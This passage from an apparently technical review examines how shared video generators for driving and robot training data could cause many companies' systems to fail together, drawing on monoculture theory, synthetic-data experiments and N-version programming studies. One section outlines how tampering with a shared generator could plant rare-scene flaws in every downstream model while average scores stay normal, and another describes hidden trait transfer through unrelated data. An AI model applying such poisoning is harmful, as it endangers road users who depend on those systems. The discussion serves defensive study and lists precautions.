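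Most real cases would lie in between, and counting the pairs of companies that share a generator is not enough to show where. Suppose the ten companies form five pairs, and each pair shares a generator that no one else uses. The expected number affected is 1, the variance is 1.8, and the chance that all ten are affected is 1 in 100,000. Suppose instead that there is a one-in-nine chance that the whole industry settles on a single generator, and that otherwise every company uses its own. The expected number and variance are the same, but the chance that all ten are affected is about 1 in 90. Eckhardt and Lee had a similar reservation about describing coincident errors with a single correlation coefficient. The chance of a failure that affects every company therefore depends heavily on whether companies cluster around several generators or one, which NVIDIA's lists of adopters do not show.

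### Where independence matters

Correlation changes expected harm when someone relies on one system to work after another has failed. There are three such cases for vehicles.

A shared cause matters most directly inside a single vehicle. A car may have two channels that each look for obstacles, either of which can apply the brakes. Nuclear plants similarly have two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The car hits the cyclist only if both channels miss her, so the crash rate is the joint failure rate. With the figures in the first example, that is 25 per million encounters, compared with 0.0036 if the channels failed independently. About 42% of one channel's failures would also occur in the other, a share close to what safety engineers call the beta factor. Using a different kind of sensor in each channel protects against a dirty lens, but Littlewood and colleagues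 warn that this alone does not make processing faults independent. If the same generated scenes trained both channels, they could share a blind spot even though one uses cameras and the other radar.

Vehicles also compensate for each other's mistakes. Suppose snow hides the centre line of a narrow road and two cars approach from opposite directions. If one drifts over the line, the other can often steer clear if it knows where the road is. Suppose each company's system has a 50% chance of misreading such a road, with the same split between good and bad generators as in the cyclist example. Both cars would drift in 25% of these meetings if their companies used different generators and in 41% if they used the same one. Two cars from a single company run identical software, so both would drift in 50%. The effect arises only when two vehicles face the same hard situation together, which is probably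 a small part of all driving.

A shared flaw can also reduce the supply of substitutes. When a regulator or a company grounds a fleet, passengers and freight need to move to another one. If flaws were independent, the other nine companies would on average have one flawed fleet among them. When all ten companies share a flaw, their fleets either stop at once or keep running with a known defect. No individual crash becomes more likely, but a city that depends on automated buses could lose all of them in a day. The harm grows faster than the number of fleets affected, so the variance matters even though the average number of flawed fleets is unchanged.

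### From hiring to crashes

Much of the theoretical debate on sharing concerns algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm or on algorithms built from the same parts. The main example is hiring. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or with a shared algorithm, which is more accurate than either evaluator but gives both firms the same ranking.

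"Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare" considers two firms hiring from the same candidates. It proves that there is always some level of accuracy at which each firm does better by using a shared algorithm, whatever the other does, but the two people hired are worse on average than if both firms had used their own evaluators. The proof requires two conditions. When two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top choice on either list must be better on average than that list's runner-up. The firm that hires later must also do better when its competitor ranks less accurately. If both firms use the algorithm, the later one gets the algorithm's runner-up, whereas a new, independent ranking might have put someone better at the top. This harm can occur without an unusual event such as a recession. It disappears if the algorithm is accurate enough, since a perfect ranking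 would give the two firms the two best candidates.

Most of this argument does not apply to driving, because the firms in the model compete for candidates, while one car's detection of a cyclist does not prevent other cars from detecting her. If a shared generator makes every company's detector more accurate, crashes that depend on a single car's mistake become rarer, with no offsetting loss elsewhere.

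The paradox can return when a vehicle has two channels. Suppose the channels are trained on separate data and each misses half of all caped cyclists. If their misses are independent, the pair misses 25%. A better shared generator cuts each channel's misses to 40%, but both now miss the same cyclists, so the pair also misses 40% and the car is worse. The car's maker would bear much of the loss from that mistake, so it has a reason to test for it. That incentive is weaker when others bear the loss. A company that adopts the most popular generator gets a better average system, while the public bears most of the harm of having fewer unaffected fleets to turn to.

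Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, defend monoculture against most objections to it. The best known is that a person rejected by one shared algorithm will be shut out everywhere. They answer that the number of jobs doesn't depend on how firms choose. With 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten end up without work whether the firms use one algorithm or ninety, and the choice only affects which ten. They allow one exception, where every firm hires anyone above a fixed score. A candidate would then have a better chance with many different algorithms, but only because there would be more jobs.

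Crashes resemble the exception because no quota fixes how many cyclists will be hit, so the argument that the total stays constant doesn't apply to them. In the ten-company example, the expected number of affected companies stays constant because each company is assumed to have the same 10% chance of a flaw in both cases, and that assumption may not hold.

Another difference favours sharing. An applicant needs only one firm to say yes, so varied algorithms help her, whereas a cyclist who rides past cars from ten companies needs all ten to see her. If each company independently has a 10% chance of the flaw, there is a 65% chance that at least one of the ten cannot detect her properly. If the flaw is shared, so that either all ten have it or none do, that chance is 10%, but every car is dangerous when the flaw occurs. Her expected number of dangerous encounters is the same in both cases.

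Hedden and Raghavan also challenge the "wisdom of crowds" claim that many varied judgments are more accurate than one. Much of the theory behind it assumes that judges err independently, but the two point out that human managers share biases and that companies' algorithms already train on overlapping data. Driving systems built without a common generator would likewise not fail independently, because their developers would still share public datasets and detector designs, and the cars would still meet dark, wet roads.

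Their most constructive proposal is to combine many algorithms into one. They simulated hiring with 1,000 candidates and random errors in each firm's estimates. A single ranking based on the average of all the firms' estimates did best, separate rankings did nearly as well, and one ordinary shared ranking did worst. A driving company might imitate this by mixing clips from several generators, so that no single generator's version of a caped cyclist dominates. Averaging works in the simulation because the errors are random and independent. Mixing clips would not help if most generators had learned the same mistake, which is a reasonable worry because Cosmos 3 and Alibaba's models share some parts.

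Hedden and Raghavan also argue that market forces limit the damage. When firms choose selfishly between shared and independent sources of information, the total quality of their hires is at least half of the best possible. This bound relies on firms being able to profit from independent information, as they do when they find good candidates their rivals overlooked. A carmaker that pays for its own rainy footage gets a better product, but the extra independence also benefits other companies' passengers. The bound also applies only to average quality and doesn't limit the chance that every fleet fails at once.

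Hedden and Raghavan are most convinced by the objection that monoculture explores too little, which does not depend on a fixed number of places. They simulate 1,000 people who each choose between two options of unknown quality, picking whichever has done better so far. When everyone sees the same record, an unlucky start can lead them to abandon the better option for good. Dividing them into groups that don't share records makes this less likely. Something similar could happen with generators if every company adopts the one with the best average score and nobody learns that a less popular one draws rain correctly.

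### What companies gain by sharing

The ten-company example holds each company's chance of a flaw at 10%, but companies use shared generators because they expect better systems. If sharing cut that chance to 5%, the expected number of affected companies would halve. The chance that all ten are affected would be 5%, still far higher than with independent flaws. This is clearly an improvement for crashes that involve one car's mistake. Whether it is an improvement overall depends on how much the industry relies on one fleet to stand in for another.

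A flaw in a shared model also has one origin. Hedden and Raghavan suggest that a single hiring algorithm makes discrimination easier to detect and remove, because outcomes follow directly from one ranking. This advantage is weaker for a shared generator. NVIDIA can correct how its model draws pedestrians, as it did with its newer re-rendering model, but each company still has to regenerate its data, retrain, and test the result.

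The largest benefit of a shared cause may be that one company's crash can warn the others. Suppose each of ten companies has a 10% chance of having a flaw, which it discovers at its first crash and repairs immediately. If the flaws are independent, the expected number of crashes is 1. If a single flaw would affect all ten but the companies keep their crashes secret, there is a 10% chance that all ten crash once, so the expected number is still 1. If the first company to crash warns the others and they act at once, the flaw causes only one crash, and the expected number falls to 0.1. This tenfold reduction comes entirely from communication, so if a company hides its crashes or does not know which generator caused them, the industry bears the shared risk without this benefit.

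Separation also has drawbacks. Littlewood and colleagues report that Boeing decided against separately written software versions for its 777 because the method would have restricted contact between software and system engineers. That contact is an important way to catch errors in the requirements. Airbus did use separately written versions in its A320.

Developers can share tests as well as data. In *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, Popov and Littlewood examine how debugging makes each version more reliable but may also make the versions more alike. If all driving companies test against one public set of rare scenarios, they will fix many of the same faults, and the remaining faults may be ones the set never exposes. Each system would be safer, but a larger fraction of its remaining failures would coincide with those of other systems.

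### Training accurate models that err differently

*Monoculture Robust Learning* studies whether one dataset can yield several accurate models that rarely all fail on the same case. Cohen and colleagues consider models that answer yes or no, and call it a conjunctive error when all $k$ of them are wrong about the same input. Their benchmark is to train each model on its own independent dataset. If a model trained this way errs on a certain input with probability $q$, all $k$ models err on it with probability $q^k$.

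With a single dataset, the outcome depends on where the errors come from, and some come from the sample. Suppose one clip in 10,000 shows a cyclist in a cape, and ten companies train on the same 10,000 randomly drawn clips. There is a 37% chance that the dataset contains no such cyclist, in which case none of the companies has any evidence about such cyclists. Changing the model or the random numbers used in training does not supply that evidence. Reducing the chance to 1% takes about 46,000 clips, and reducing it to 0.01% takes about 92,000. Cohen and colleagues prove that, for some problems, the dataset must grow at least in proportion to $\log(1/\gamma)$ to reduce the chance of a conjunctive error to $\gamma$.

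Other errors come from chance inside the training process, such as the random starting values of a model's parameters. Here the same data can be enough. Cohen and colleagues consider training methods whose answer on any given input, for fixed random numbers, would stay the same on a fresh dataset with probability at least $1 - \rho$. This property is called pointwise replicability. If $q$ is below one half, then $k$ runs on one dataset with fresh random numbers all err with probability at most

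$$(2q + \sqrt{\rho})^k$$

for all but a fraction $\sqrt{\rho}$ of possible datasets. With $q = 0.1$, $\rho = 0.01$ and five models, the bound is about 0.24%, and it holds for at least 90% of datasets. Five independent datasets would give 0.001%.

The result is surprising because a property that makes a method stable across datasets also guarantees useful variety between runs. But the data needed for pointwise replicability grows roughly as $1/\rho^2$ or faster, so Cohen and colleagues recommend dividing the data among the models unless a developer needs replicability for some other reason. They also draw on an earlier result that, for a fixed amount of data, training two models on separate halves can give fewer joint errors than training one model on everything and using it twice. That result holds in an idealised setting where some available model is always right. A company could follow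 this advice for two redundant channels in a car, since it controls both. Rival companies would have little reason to give up half their data to protect each other's passengers.

These guarantees assume that training examples are random draws from the world in which the models will work, and that the labels are correct. Generated clips meet neither assumption when the generator depicts something wrongly. If it always draws the caped cyclist as a shapeless figure, a detector that learns only from those clips is likely to miss her almost every time, so $q$ is close to 1 and the bound does not apply. Dividing the clips among ten companies would give each company clips with the same flaw. Cohen and colleagues similarly conclude that repeating only the later training stage cannot generally repair a blind spot created by shared pretrained weights. In both cases a company needs information from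 outside the shared source, such as its own recordings of real cyclists in the rain.

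## Experiments on what generated data passes to the models trained on it

The cyclist calculations assumed that a generator's flaw passes in full to every detector trained on its clips. Few experiments test this directly. Most train a model partly or wholly on generated data and measure its performance on real images. Generated data usually helps a little when the model also trains on plenty of real data, but replacing real data with generated data can greatly reduce performance on real images. A developer who tests only on generated images will not see that drop.

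### Driving models trained on a mixture

Besides the camera-based vehicle detector, Ren and colleagues used Cosmos clips to help train a lane detector, a vehicle detector that uses laser scans, and a policy that predicts the car's path over the next five seconds. They kept the real clips throughout and varied how many generated ones they added.

The lane detector's scores in the table run from 0 to 1 and penalise both missed and false lines. Training used 2,000 real clips and an equal number of generated clips in each pass. As a control, the team tried ordinary image filters that imitate rain, fog and darkness without a generator.

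| Test footage | Real clips only | With image filters | With generated clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.532 | 0.546 | 0.566 |
| Rain | 0.458 | 0.483 | 0.506 |
| Fog | 0.524 | 0.551 | 0.572 |
| Night | 0.547 | 0.558 | 0.581 |

Generated clips helped most in rain and fog, and least at night. The filters alone produced between a third and just over half of each gain. A good part of the benefit therefore seems to come from varied light and visibility, which a generator can supply even if it draws particular objects badly.

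Generated clips help less when a developer has more real footage. For the camera-based vehicle detector, they raised the score in fog by 16% when the team had 2,000 real clips and by 6% when it had 20,000. A larger archive of real examples probably also does more to outweigh a generator's mistakes.

Some scores fell when generated data was added. When the detector used all six of the car's cameras, its score in fog was 0.320 with real clips only, 0.328 with a synthetic share of one third, and 0.317 with a share of one half. Generated laser scans improved the detection of buses from 0.155 to 0.181 but slightly worsened the detection of cars, from 0.371 to 0.366. These drops are small enough to be chance, but they show how an average can rise while one category gets worse. The path-predicting policy still improved with a larger synthetic share. With three generated clips for every real one,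 its error was 5% lower than with its 135,000 real clips alone.

On a test set with human labels, Ren and colleagues found that a detector trained on 1,000 real clips plus all their generated ones did about as well as one trained on 9.3 times as many real clips. But the generated scenes took their layouts from up to 52,000 other real recordings, so the detector was learning from real traffic as well as from the generator.

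### Longer training can look like better data

Training length also complicates the results for the camera-based detector. Ren and colleagues trained it for 12 epochs (passes through the training data), and adding generated clips makes each epoch longer. Unless they compensated, the detector also got more training. The lane results are less open to this objection, because the filters were added in the same proportions as the generated clips and the generated clips still did better.

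In *Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks*, Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2025), from Peking University and the carmaker Xiaomi, criticise how earlier studies tested generated data. Those studies usually trained a detector on generated data and then on real data, and compared it with a detector trained only on the real data for half as many epochs. Zeng, Wu and colleagues gave the real-only detector the same number of epochs as the others.

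On nuScenes, a public driving dataset with 28,130 real training samples, the detector trained only on real data scored 34.5 out of 100 after standard training and 38.4 after twice as much. With doubled training, detectors that used data from earlier generators scored at most 38.1 (SubjectDrive), and those using Panacea's data scored 37.1. Their advantage over the detector trained only on real data came from the extra epochs.

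Zeng and colleagues then tested their own generator, Dream4Drive, which edits real footage instead of creating whole scenes. Software extracts maps of depth, surface direction and edges from a real video and blanks out the region where an object will go. It then places a 3D model of the object there and renders it from each of the car's six cameras. A video generator turns the maps into realistic footage. Because the software sets the object's position, the label is known.

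Adding 420 of these samples, less than 2% of the real total, raised the score from 34.5 to 36.1 with standard training. With doubled training, it raised the score only from 38.4 to 38.7, which could be chance. Doubling the training without any generated data added 3.9 points.

If generated clips add so little after proper training, carmakers have less reason to let them dominate a dataset, which would limit how far a flaw could spread. But a small overall share gives only limited protection, because developers aim generated clips at rare situations. Suppose a company has a million real images, 50 of which show cyclists in rain capes, and adds 450 generated images of such cyclists. Generated images then make up less than 0.05% of the dataset but 90% of the images of caped cyclists. This concentration is presumably why Ren and colleagues could improve their policy in scenes with pedestrians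 and cyclists by adding so few clips. If the generator had drawn those cyclists wrongly, its mistakes would have had the same concentrated influence.

### Classifiers trained only on generated images

In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers only on generated pictures. They took 200 categories from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and used each of 13 image generators released between 2022 and 2025 to make 500 pictures of each category from its name alone. They trained a classifier on each generator's 100,000 pictures, then tested it on real photographs and on new pictures from the same generator. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the generators.

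| Training images | Real photographs | Same generator's pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 73.0 | not applicable |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) | 45.5 | 79.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 (2023) | 30.5 | 51.6 |
| SDXL (2023) | 30.5 | 83.2 |
| SDXL Turbo (2023) | 10.3 | 99.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 (2024) | 39.4 | 92.6 |
| Flux-dev (2024) | 19.3 | 95.5 |
| Lumina 2.0 (2025) | 24.7 | 93.3 |
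| Qwen-Image (2025) | 9.9 | 97.9 |

Newer generators mostly produced worse training data, although the decline was uneven. The same happened with object detectors, which scored 20.2 after training on real images, 11.9 after training on images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 3.1 after training on images from Qwen-Image.

The newer models follow prompts more faithfully and make more attractive pictures, which seems to be part of the problem. Given only a category name, they tend to produce a sharp subject in the middle of the frame on a plain or blurred background. Adamkiewicz and colleagues measured this loss of variety with coverage, the fraction of real photographs that have at least one generated picture nearby in a network's internal representation. Classifiers did better on real photographs when their training pictures had higher coverage.

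Coverage and accuracy both rose when the generator worked from longer prompts, which a language model wrote by describing each real photograph in two or three sentences. Fine texture barely improved, however, and developers cannot use this method for situations they have no real images of.

Some of the detail is lost in encoding and decoding alone, even when nothing is generated. Like Cosmos 3, these generators pass every image through an encoder and a decoder. The team passed real photographs through only the encoders and decoders of three generators, then trained classifiers on the results. Accuracy fell from 73.0% to about 70%. For classifiers that could use only fine detail, it fell from 51.6% to between 37.1% and 37.7%. Cosmos 3 shares its encoder with one of Alibaba's models, but the similar results across these three suggest that generators with different encoders might also lose much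 of the same detail.

A driving company is unlikely to see anything like the drop to 9.9%, because it keeps its real footage and re-rendering begins with real layouts and long captions. A robot developer with no real examples of a new behaviour, as in the *DreamGen* experiments, is a closer match. Even that comparison is loose, because Adamkiewicz and colleagues studied still images, mostly of single subjects, and they caution that results may differ for other tasks or larger training sets.

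### Why tests on generated images miss the loss

A developer who splits a generated dataset into training and test sets, as is routine, would see the 97.9% for Qwen-Image but not the 9.9%. The test pictures have the same centred subjects and plain backgrounds as the training pictures, so they lack the variety that the classifier hasn't learned to handle.

Running an established detector on the generated data does not reveal a lack of variety either. Adamkiewicz and colleagues found that classifiers trained on photographs easily recognised most generated pictures, because each picture looks right on its own. NVIDIA's check on its re-rendering models, which compared detector scores on real and generated versions of the same clips, has the same limit. It can detect that a pedestrian has turned into a truck, but not that every cyclist in the dataset looks alike.

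Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?*, put the problem in mathematical terms. Let $P$ describe how often each kind of image occurs in reality and $Q$ how often it occurs in a generator's output. Assume that the correct label for any given image is the same in both. Some real images belong to kinds that the generator produces and others to kinds that it never produces, so the error rate in reality has two parts:

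$$\mathrm{err}_P = \mathrm{err}_{\text{covered}} + \mathrm{err}_{\text{uncovered}}$$

Training on generated images provably works if the generator covers every kind of real image and none is more than a fixed number of times as common in reality as in the generator's output. If the model is also flexible enough to represent the right answer, the bound on its excess error over the best possible classifier shrinks as $n^{-1/4}$ with $n$ training images, the same rate that Odunlami and colleagues prove for real training data. The bound's constant factor may be larger for generated images, so the developer may need many more of them than real ones.

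If there are images the generator never produces, a model's error on them can take any value without changing its score on generated test images. Odunlami and colleagues prove that a flexible enough family of models contains a classifier that is almost perfect on generated images and almost as wrong as possible on all the others. More generated data cannot rule out this classifier. For example, if a generator never produces cyclists in capes, a detector that misses all of them can get the same score on generated clips as one that finds them all.

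The excess error can again be bounded if neither the model nor the correct answer changes abruptly between similar images. It is then at most the chance that a real image lies too far from every generated image the model gets right. Nobody knows how to check that condition in advance for photographs.

The team also looked for the bad classifier in practice. They captioned 10,400 photographs of big cats and bears and had four recent generators recreate them, one of them only in part. A network could tell the real images from the generated ones almost perfectly, which suggests that the two sets hardly overlap. The team then trained classifiers on generated images with correct labels and real images with reversed labels. These classifiers had error rates of up to 0.5% on generated images and 99.25% on real ones.

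When Odunlami and colleagues trained 90 network designs normally on generated images alone, those with lower error on generated images also tended to have lower error on photographs. With images from Qwen-Image, differences in one error rate accounted for 92% of the differences in the other.

The correlation holds within a single generator, so it is compatible with the collapse in the earlier table. A developer can use a generated test to help rank designs, but not to rank generators or measure how good a detector is. Classifiers trained on images from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and from SDXL both reached 30.5% accuracy on photographs, although they scored 51.6% and 83.2%, respectively, on their own generators' pictures.

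The theory covers gaps in what a generator depicts and assumes that labels are correct, which fails when re-rendering puts a truck where the label says "pedestrian". Whether the flaw is a gap or a wrong depiction may affect whether companies fail together. In one simulation, Odunlami and colleagues gradually moved the generated data away from the real data. At a certain distance, some runs of the same set-up still found the best possible classifier while others did no better than guessing. Models can behave differently where their training data has a gap, so two companies' detectors might disagree about a cyclist the generator never shows. But if the same wrong depiction recurs in both companies' clips, both detectors learn the same wrong answer. This inference from a toy problem suggests that wrong depictions are the more likely source of common-mode failure.

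### Errors in current generators

NVIDIA has measured some of the errors that adopters start with. For *Cosmos 3*, it wrote 570 prompts for physical scenes such as driving, construction sites, industrial robots and moving fluids. A Google model judged each generated image against a list of yes-or-no criteria. Cosmos 3 Super met 89.6% of them and the smaller Nano met 82.1%. Google's image generator met 89.7%, so the strongest models failed about one criterion in ten.

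The general models were much worse at lettering. On a test of English text in complex scenes, Nano scored 24 out of 100 for accuracy by one measure, and on a Chinese test it scored below 5. A version of Super that NVIDIA had trained further for images scored 81 on the English test and 32 on the Chinese one. Street scenes generated with Nano will probably contain many unreadable signs.

NVIDIA reports summary scores of 80.0 for video generated from text and 82.8 for video generated from an opening image, 1.5 to 2 points above Alibaba's Wan2.2. Summary scores don't distinguish one-off errors from the repeated ones that are the concern here.

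Automatic filters might catch some of these errors, but NVIDIA's tests of video understanding are discouraging. In one benchmark, a model must classify 300 clips, divided equally among collisions, near collisions and ordinary driving. Guessing would score 33.3%. A Qwen model with 8 billion parameters scored 34.0%, and one with 32 billion scored 37.3%. Ren and colleagues had used an earlier, slightly smaller Qwen model to screen their clips, though only for visual glitches. Cosmos 3 Super scored 79.3%, so the best checker for generated crash scenes may be a model from the same family as the generator, but its checks would not be independent.

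Night scenes are another known difficulty. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial image editors by having them add fog, rain, snow or darkness to 40 clear-day driving photographs. Three vision-language models then judged whether each result looked convincing and kept the original scene intact. For rain and snow, images from the best editors passed as often as real photographs or slightly more often. For night scenes, all the real photographs passed, compared with 95.8% of images from the best editors and 17.6% from the weakest.

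The night-time gap is weak evidence against the best editors, since it amounts to about five rejections in 120 judgments. A second measure, distance from real night photographs in a network's representation, was 65 to 110 times larger for every editor's night images than for held-out real ones. Ruck and colleagues suspect that this measure mainly reflects overall colour and brightness. In a more direct test by Ren and colleagues, detectors improved on real night footage after training that included generated night scenes.

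The way the best editors failed may matter more than how often they failed. For two of the four, from OpenAI and Alibaba, 74% and 67% of rejections respectively were solely because the editor had changed objects in the scene or their arrangement, though the weather looked right. In re-rendered training data, each such change would leave a wrong label.

Some of these errors may be predictable. According to *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026), world models invent false outcomes mainly for combinations of situation and action that are rare in their training data. The researchers trained a 350-million-parameter world model on data from many tasks so they could compare its errors with its training data. Three signals available while the model runs could detect the false outcomes without labels. Training that accounted for the gaps in the data reduced these errors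 without adding overhead.

If large video generators behave the same way, their errors will cluster in the rare situations that companies most want them to depict. Companies that use the same generator for the same rare situation would then get clips from one of its least reliable areas. The team adapted its model to an unfamiliar environment with as few as 50 recorded runs, so a company might be able to correct its own copy of a generator with modest data if it knows where the errors are. Cosmos 3 Nano has about 46 times as many parameters as the team's model and learned from far messier video, so neither the problem nor the remedy is certain to carry over.

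### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The flaws described so far were all visible in the generated data, at least to someone who looked for them. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found that a model can also pass on traits through data that seem unrelated to them. They instructed a language model to love owls and had it produce lists of numbers. They discarded anything that was not a plain list of numbers and trained a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy named owls more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

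The effect mostly vanished when the two models had different origins. An exception involved two OpenAI models that share the same starting parameters. A short calculation shows why the starting point matters. Let teacher and student begin with identical parameters, and let $\delta$ be the small change that gives the teacher its trait. On any input, their outputs now differ by about $J\delta$, where the matrix $J$ records how strongly each output responds to each parameter. If the student learns to copy the teacher's output, its first training step moves its parameters in the direction $J^\top J\delta$. Comparing that direction with the teacher's change gives

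$$\delta \cdot J^\top J\,\delta = \lVert J\delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student therefore moves either towards the teacher's change or at right angles to it, whatever the input is about. If the models start with different parameters, $J$ differs between them and the guarantee no longer holds.

This is reassuring for most detectors. BEVFormer, for example, does not start from Cosmos weights, so it should learn only what the clips visibly contain. Robot policies are more exposed because companies now build them on Cosmos, as with GR00T 2. NVIDIA also built a robot policy from Cosmos 3 Nano. According to *Cosmos 3*, it scored 39.7 on a robot test, against 28.1 for an established competing policy.

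If a company trains a model from public Cosmos weights on clips generated by those same weights, the model already has the base model's tendencies, and the clips can at most reinforce them. Hidden transfer becomes a separate problem when someone alters the generator and shares its clips with developers who start from the original weights. The clips that Ren and colleagues released fit this description because they came from a Cosmos model trained further on driving footage. A driving policy built on the original model and trained to predict those clips might acquire tendencies of the altered generator that nobody could find by watching the video.

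Whether this happens with video is unknown, because Cloud and colleagues tested language models and a small image classifier. Their student models also learned to reproduce the teacher's output, while many robot policies learn only movements, often from labels that another model estimated. A policy that predicts video and movement together, as Cosmos 3 can, is closer to their experiment. If starting weights matter as much for video as for text, a policy built on Cosmos 3 should pick up little from clips made with earlier Cosmos models.

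Somebody could also tamper with a shared generator. Developers adapt open models and pass them on, and a company that downloads an adapted copy may not know what has changed. In principle, an attacker who altered a popular copy could affect every company that trained on its output without touching any of their systems, and could limit the change to rare scenes so that average scores stayed normal. The reversed-label classifier that Odunlami and colleagues built shows that tests on generated images can miss even near-total failure on real ones. Useful precautions include getting weights and datasets from the original publisher, checking that the files match the published versions, recording which model version made each clip, and testing on real footage that was not used in the generation.

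### One downstream team at a time

In nearly all these experiments, a single team built the generator, trained the downstream models and scored the results, as Ren and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues each did. Their work is evidence about whether generated data helps or harms one developer, and to what extent real data changes that effect, but it cannot show whether two developers' models would fail in the same way, such as by missing the same cyclist. In the driving experiments, neither team planted a known error in the clips and raised the synthetic share until the error appeared on real roads, so there is no measured threshold between a harmless share and a harmful one.

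The experiment closest to several companies sharing a data source is by Odunlami and colleagues, who trained 90 model designs on the same generated images. They compared the designs' overall error rates. The useful figure for common-mode failure would be the number of photographs that most of the 90 designs got wrong, compared with the same number for designs trained on real photographs.

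## Experiments on separately built systems that share data or a specification

To learn whether separately built systems fail together, an experimenter can run several of them on the same test cases and record which systems fail on which cases. Software engineers did this in the 1980s with programs written by students, and a 2026 experiment repeated it with programs written by AI agents. Machine-learning researchers have run related experiments on models that share training data. None of these experiments used a world foundation model.

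### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

The best-known experiment is by Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Working separately from the same written requirements, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Much of the work is geometry, such as deciding whether a set of radar points fits inside a circle of a given radius. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. The tests were different for each program because a common set would have removed the same faults from all of them.

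Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs. They counted a program as failing on an input if any of its 241 results differed from the reference program's.

The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the average program failed about 700 times in a million. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same input about 127 times, according to the blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* from Shape of Code (2026). It actually happened 1,255 times. Independent failures would also have led three or more programs to fail together on less than one input in the million, but there were 704 such inputs. On two of them, eight programs failed.

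Programs written at different universities also failed together, so a shared classroom does not explain the joint failures. One program from the University of Virginia and one from the University of California at Irvine both failed on 325 inputs, while their individual failure rates predict about two such inputs if the programs fail independently.

Some of the shared mistakes were misconceptions about mathematics. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds. This fault made more than one of their programs fail on the same input only eight times. Other programmers checked whether three points lie on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. This fault made one program fail 231 times and another only 37 times, but the first failed whenever the second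 did. Two systems can therefore have the same flaw and very different failure rates, so similar average scores are neither necessary nor sufficient for a shared cause.

Other researchers objected that a stricter development process would have removed the shared faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson cited a NASA-led study of 20 programs that used a process much like the one their critics recommended. That study also found that failures were not independent. They added that many of the faults behind joint failures in their own experiment looked unrelated and sat in different parts of the programs, but the same difficult inputs triggered them. Two driving companies could likewise find no bugs in common and still have cars that miss the same cyclist.

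Majority voting among three programs still cut the average failure rate from about 700 per million to about 40. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have fallen to about one.

### The same specification, given to coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. They gave the original requirements, word for word, to five agent systems running 23 language models between them, and asked for versions in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 resulting configurations, 48 produced a program that passed 200 random tests. Ron and colleagues ran these 48 programs on a million inputs and found 429 inputs on which two or more failed. If the programs had failed independently, the expected number would have been 115.

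The ratio of 3.7 understates how alike the programs were, because one very poor program inflated the number of joint failures expected by chance. It failed on 10,469 inputs, and its chance overlaps with the others account for about 85 of the 115 expected joint failures. The gap between expected and actual joint failures was wider within each language. By chance, the 13 Pascal programs would have failed together about three times, the 17 Rust programs five times and the 18 Python programs 24 times, but each group did so 419 times. A recalculation by Shape of Code gives slightly different counts but the same pattern.

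The number 419 recurs because a large group of programs failed on the same inputs. The published totals are consistent with 18 of the 48 programs all failing on one set of 419 inputs and two other programs both failing on ten more. If so, a vote among three programs fails on at least one input when two or more of them come from the group of 18, which is true of 5,406 possible trios, or when the trio includes the other pair, which is true of another 46. The total of 5,452 is exactly the number of trios that failed at least once in the experiment.

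Most of these failures came from one mistake. Two of the requirements depend on whether three points can fit inside a circle of a given radius. The right test uses the smallest circle that contains the points, but many agents computed the circle that passes through all three. For points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest containing circle has a radius of 5, while the circle through all three has a radius of 13. A program with the wrong test would wrongly report that these points do not fit inside a circle of radius 8.

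Ron and colleagues trace many of the joint failures to parts of the specification that are "particularly hard or ambiguous". The circle question is hard but not ambiguous, since it has one right answer. A smaller group of failures came from ambiguity, because the requirements do not specify how to compute certain angles, and two reasonable methods give different answers when an angle is extremely close to the limit.

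Programs written in different languages or by different agent systems still often failed on the same inputs. Of the 146 pairs in which the two programs used different languages and both failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. The same was true of 87 of 158 pairs from different agent systems, compared with 34 of 52 pairs from the same system. None of the programs from OpenAI's Codex that passed the 200 tests failed in the main campaign, but a buyer who wanted protection from the circle mistake would have needed to know in advance which supplier avoided it.

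A majority vote among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Most of the benefit came from outvoting the worst program. The largest number of failures fell from 10,469 to 419, but the 95th percentile fell only from 429 to 419.

| | 27 student programs | 48 agent programs |
|---|---|---|
| Failures per million, average program | 702 | 387 |
| Inputs that defeated two or more programs | 1,255 | 429 |
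| The same, if failures were independent | 127 | 115 |
| Failures per million, majority of three | about 40 | 131 |
| The same, if failures were independent | about 1 | about 0.3 |

The agents' programs were better on average, but trios of them were worse than trios of student programs. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) proposes a useful measure of this effect, the actual gain from voting as a share of the gain expected if failures were independent. Applied to the failure rates in the table, it gives about 94% for the students and 66% for the agents. The comparison is loose, because the two experiments used different reference programs and the students' figure for trios is rounded. Still, it is a measured case of the trade-off in the earlier example, where two channels share a better generator and each channel improves but the pair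 gets worse.

The reason so many agents took the same shortcut is less clear. Language models are trained on overlapping text, and the wrong formula may be common in it. The geometry may also be hard. The experiment used a single specification and one program per configuration, so it cannot separate the two explanations.

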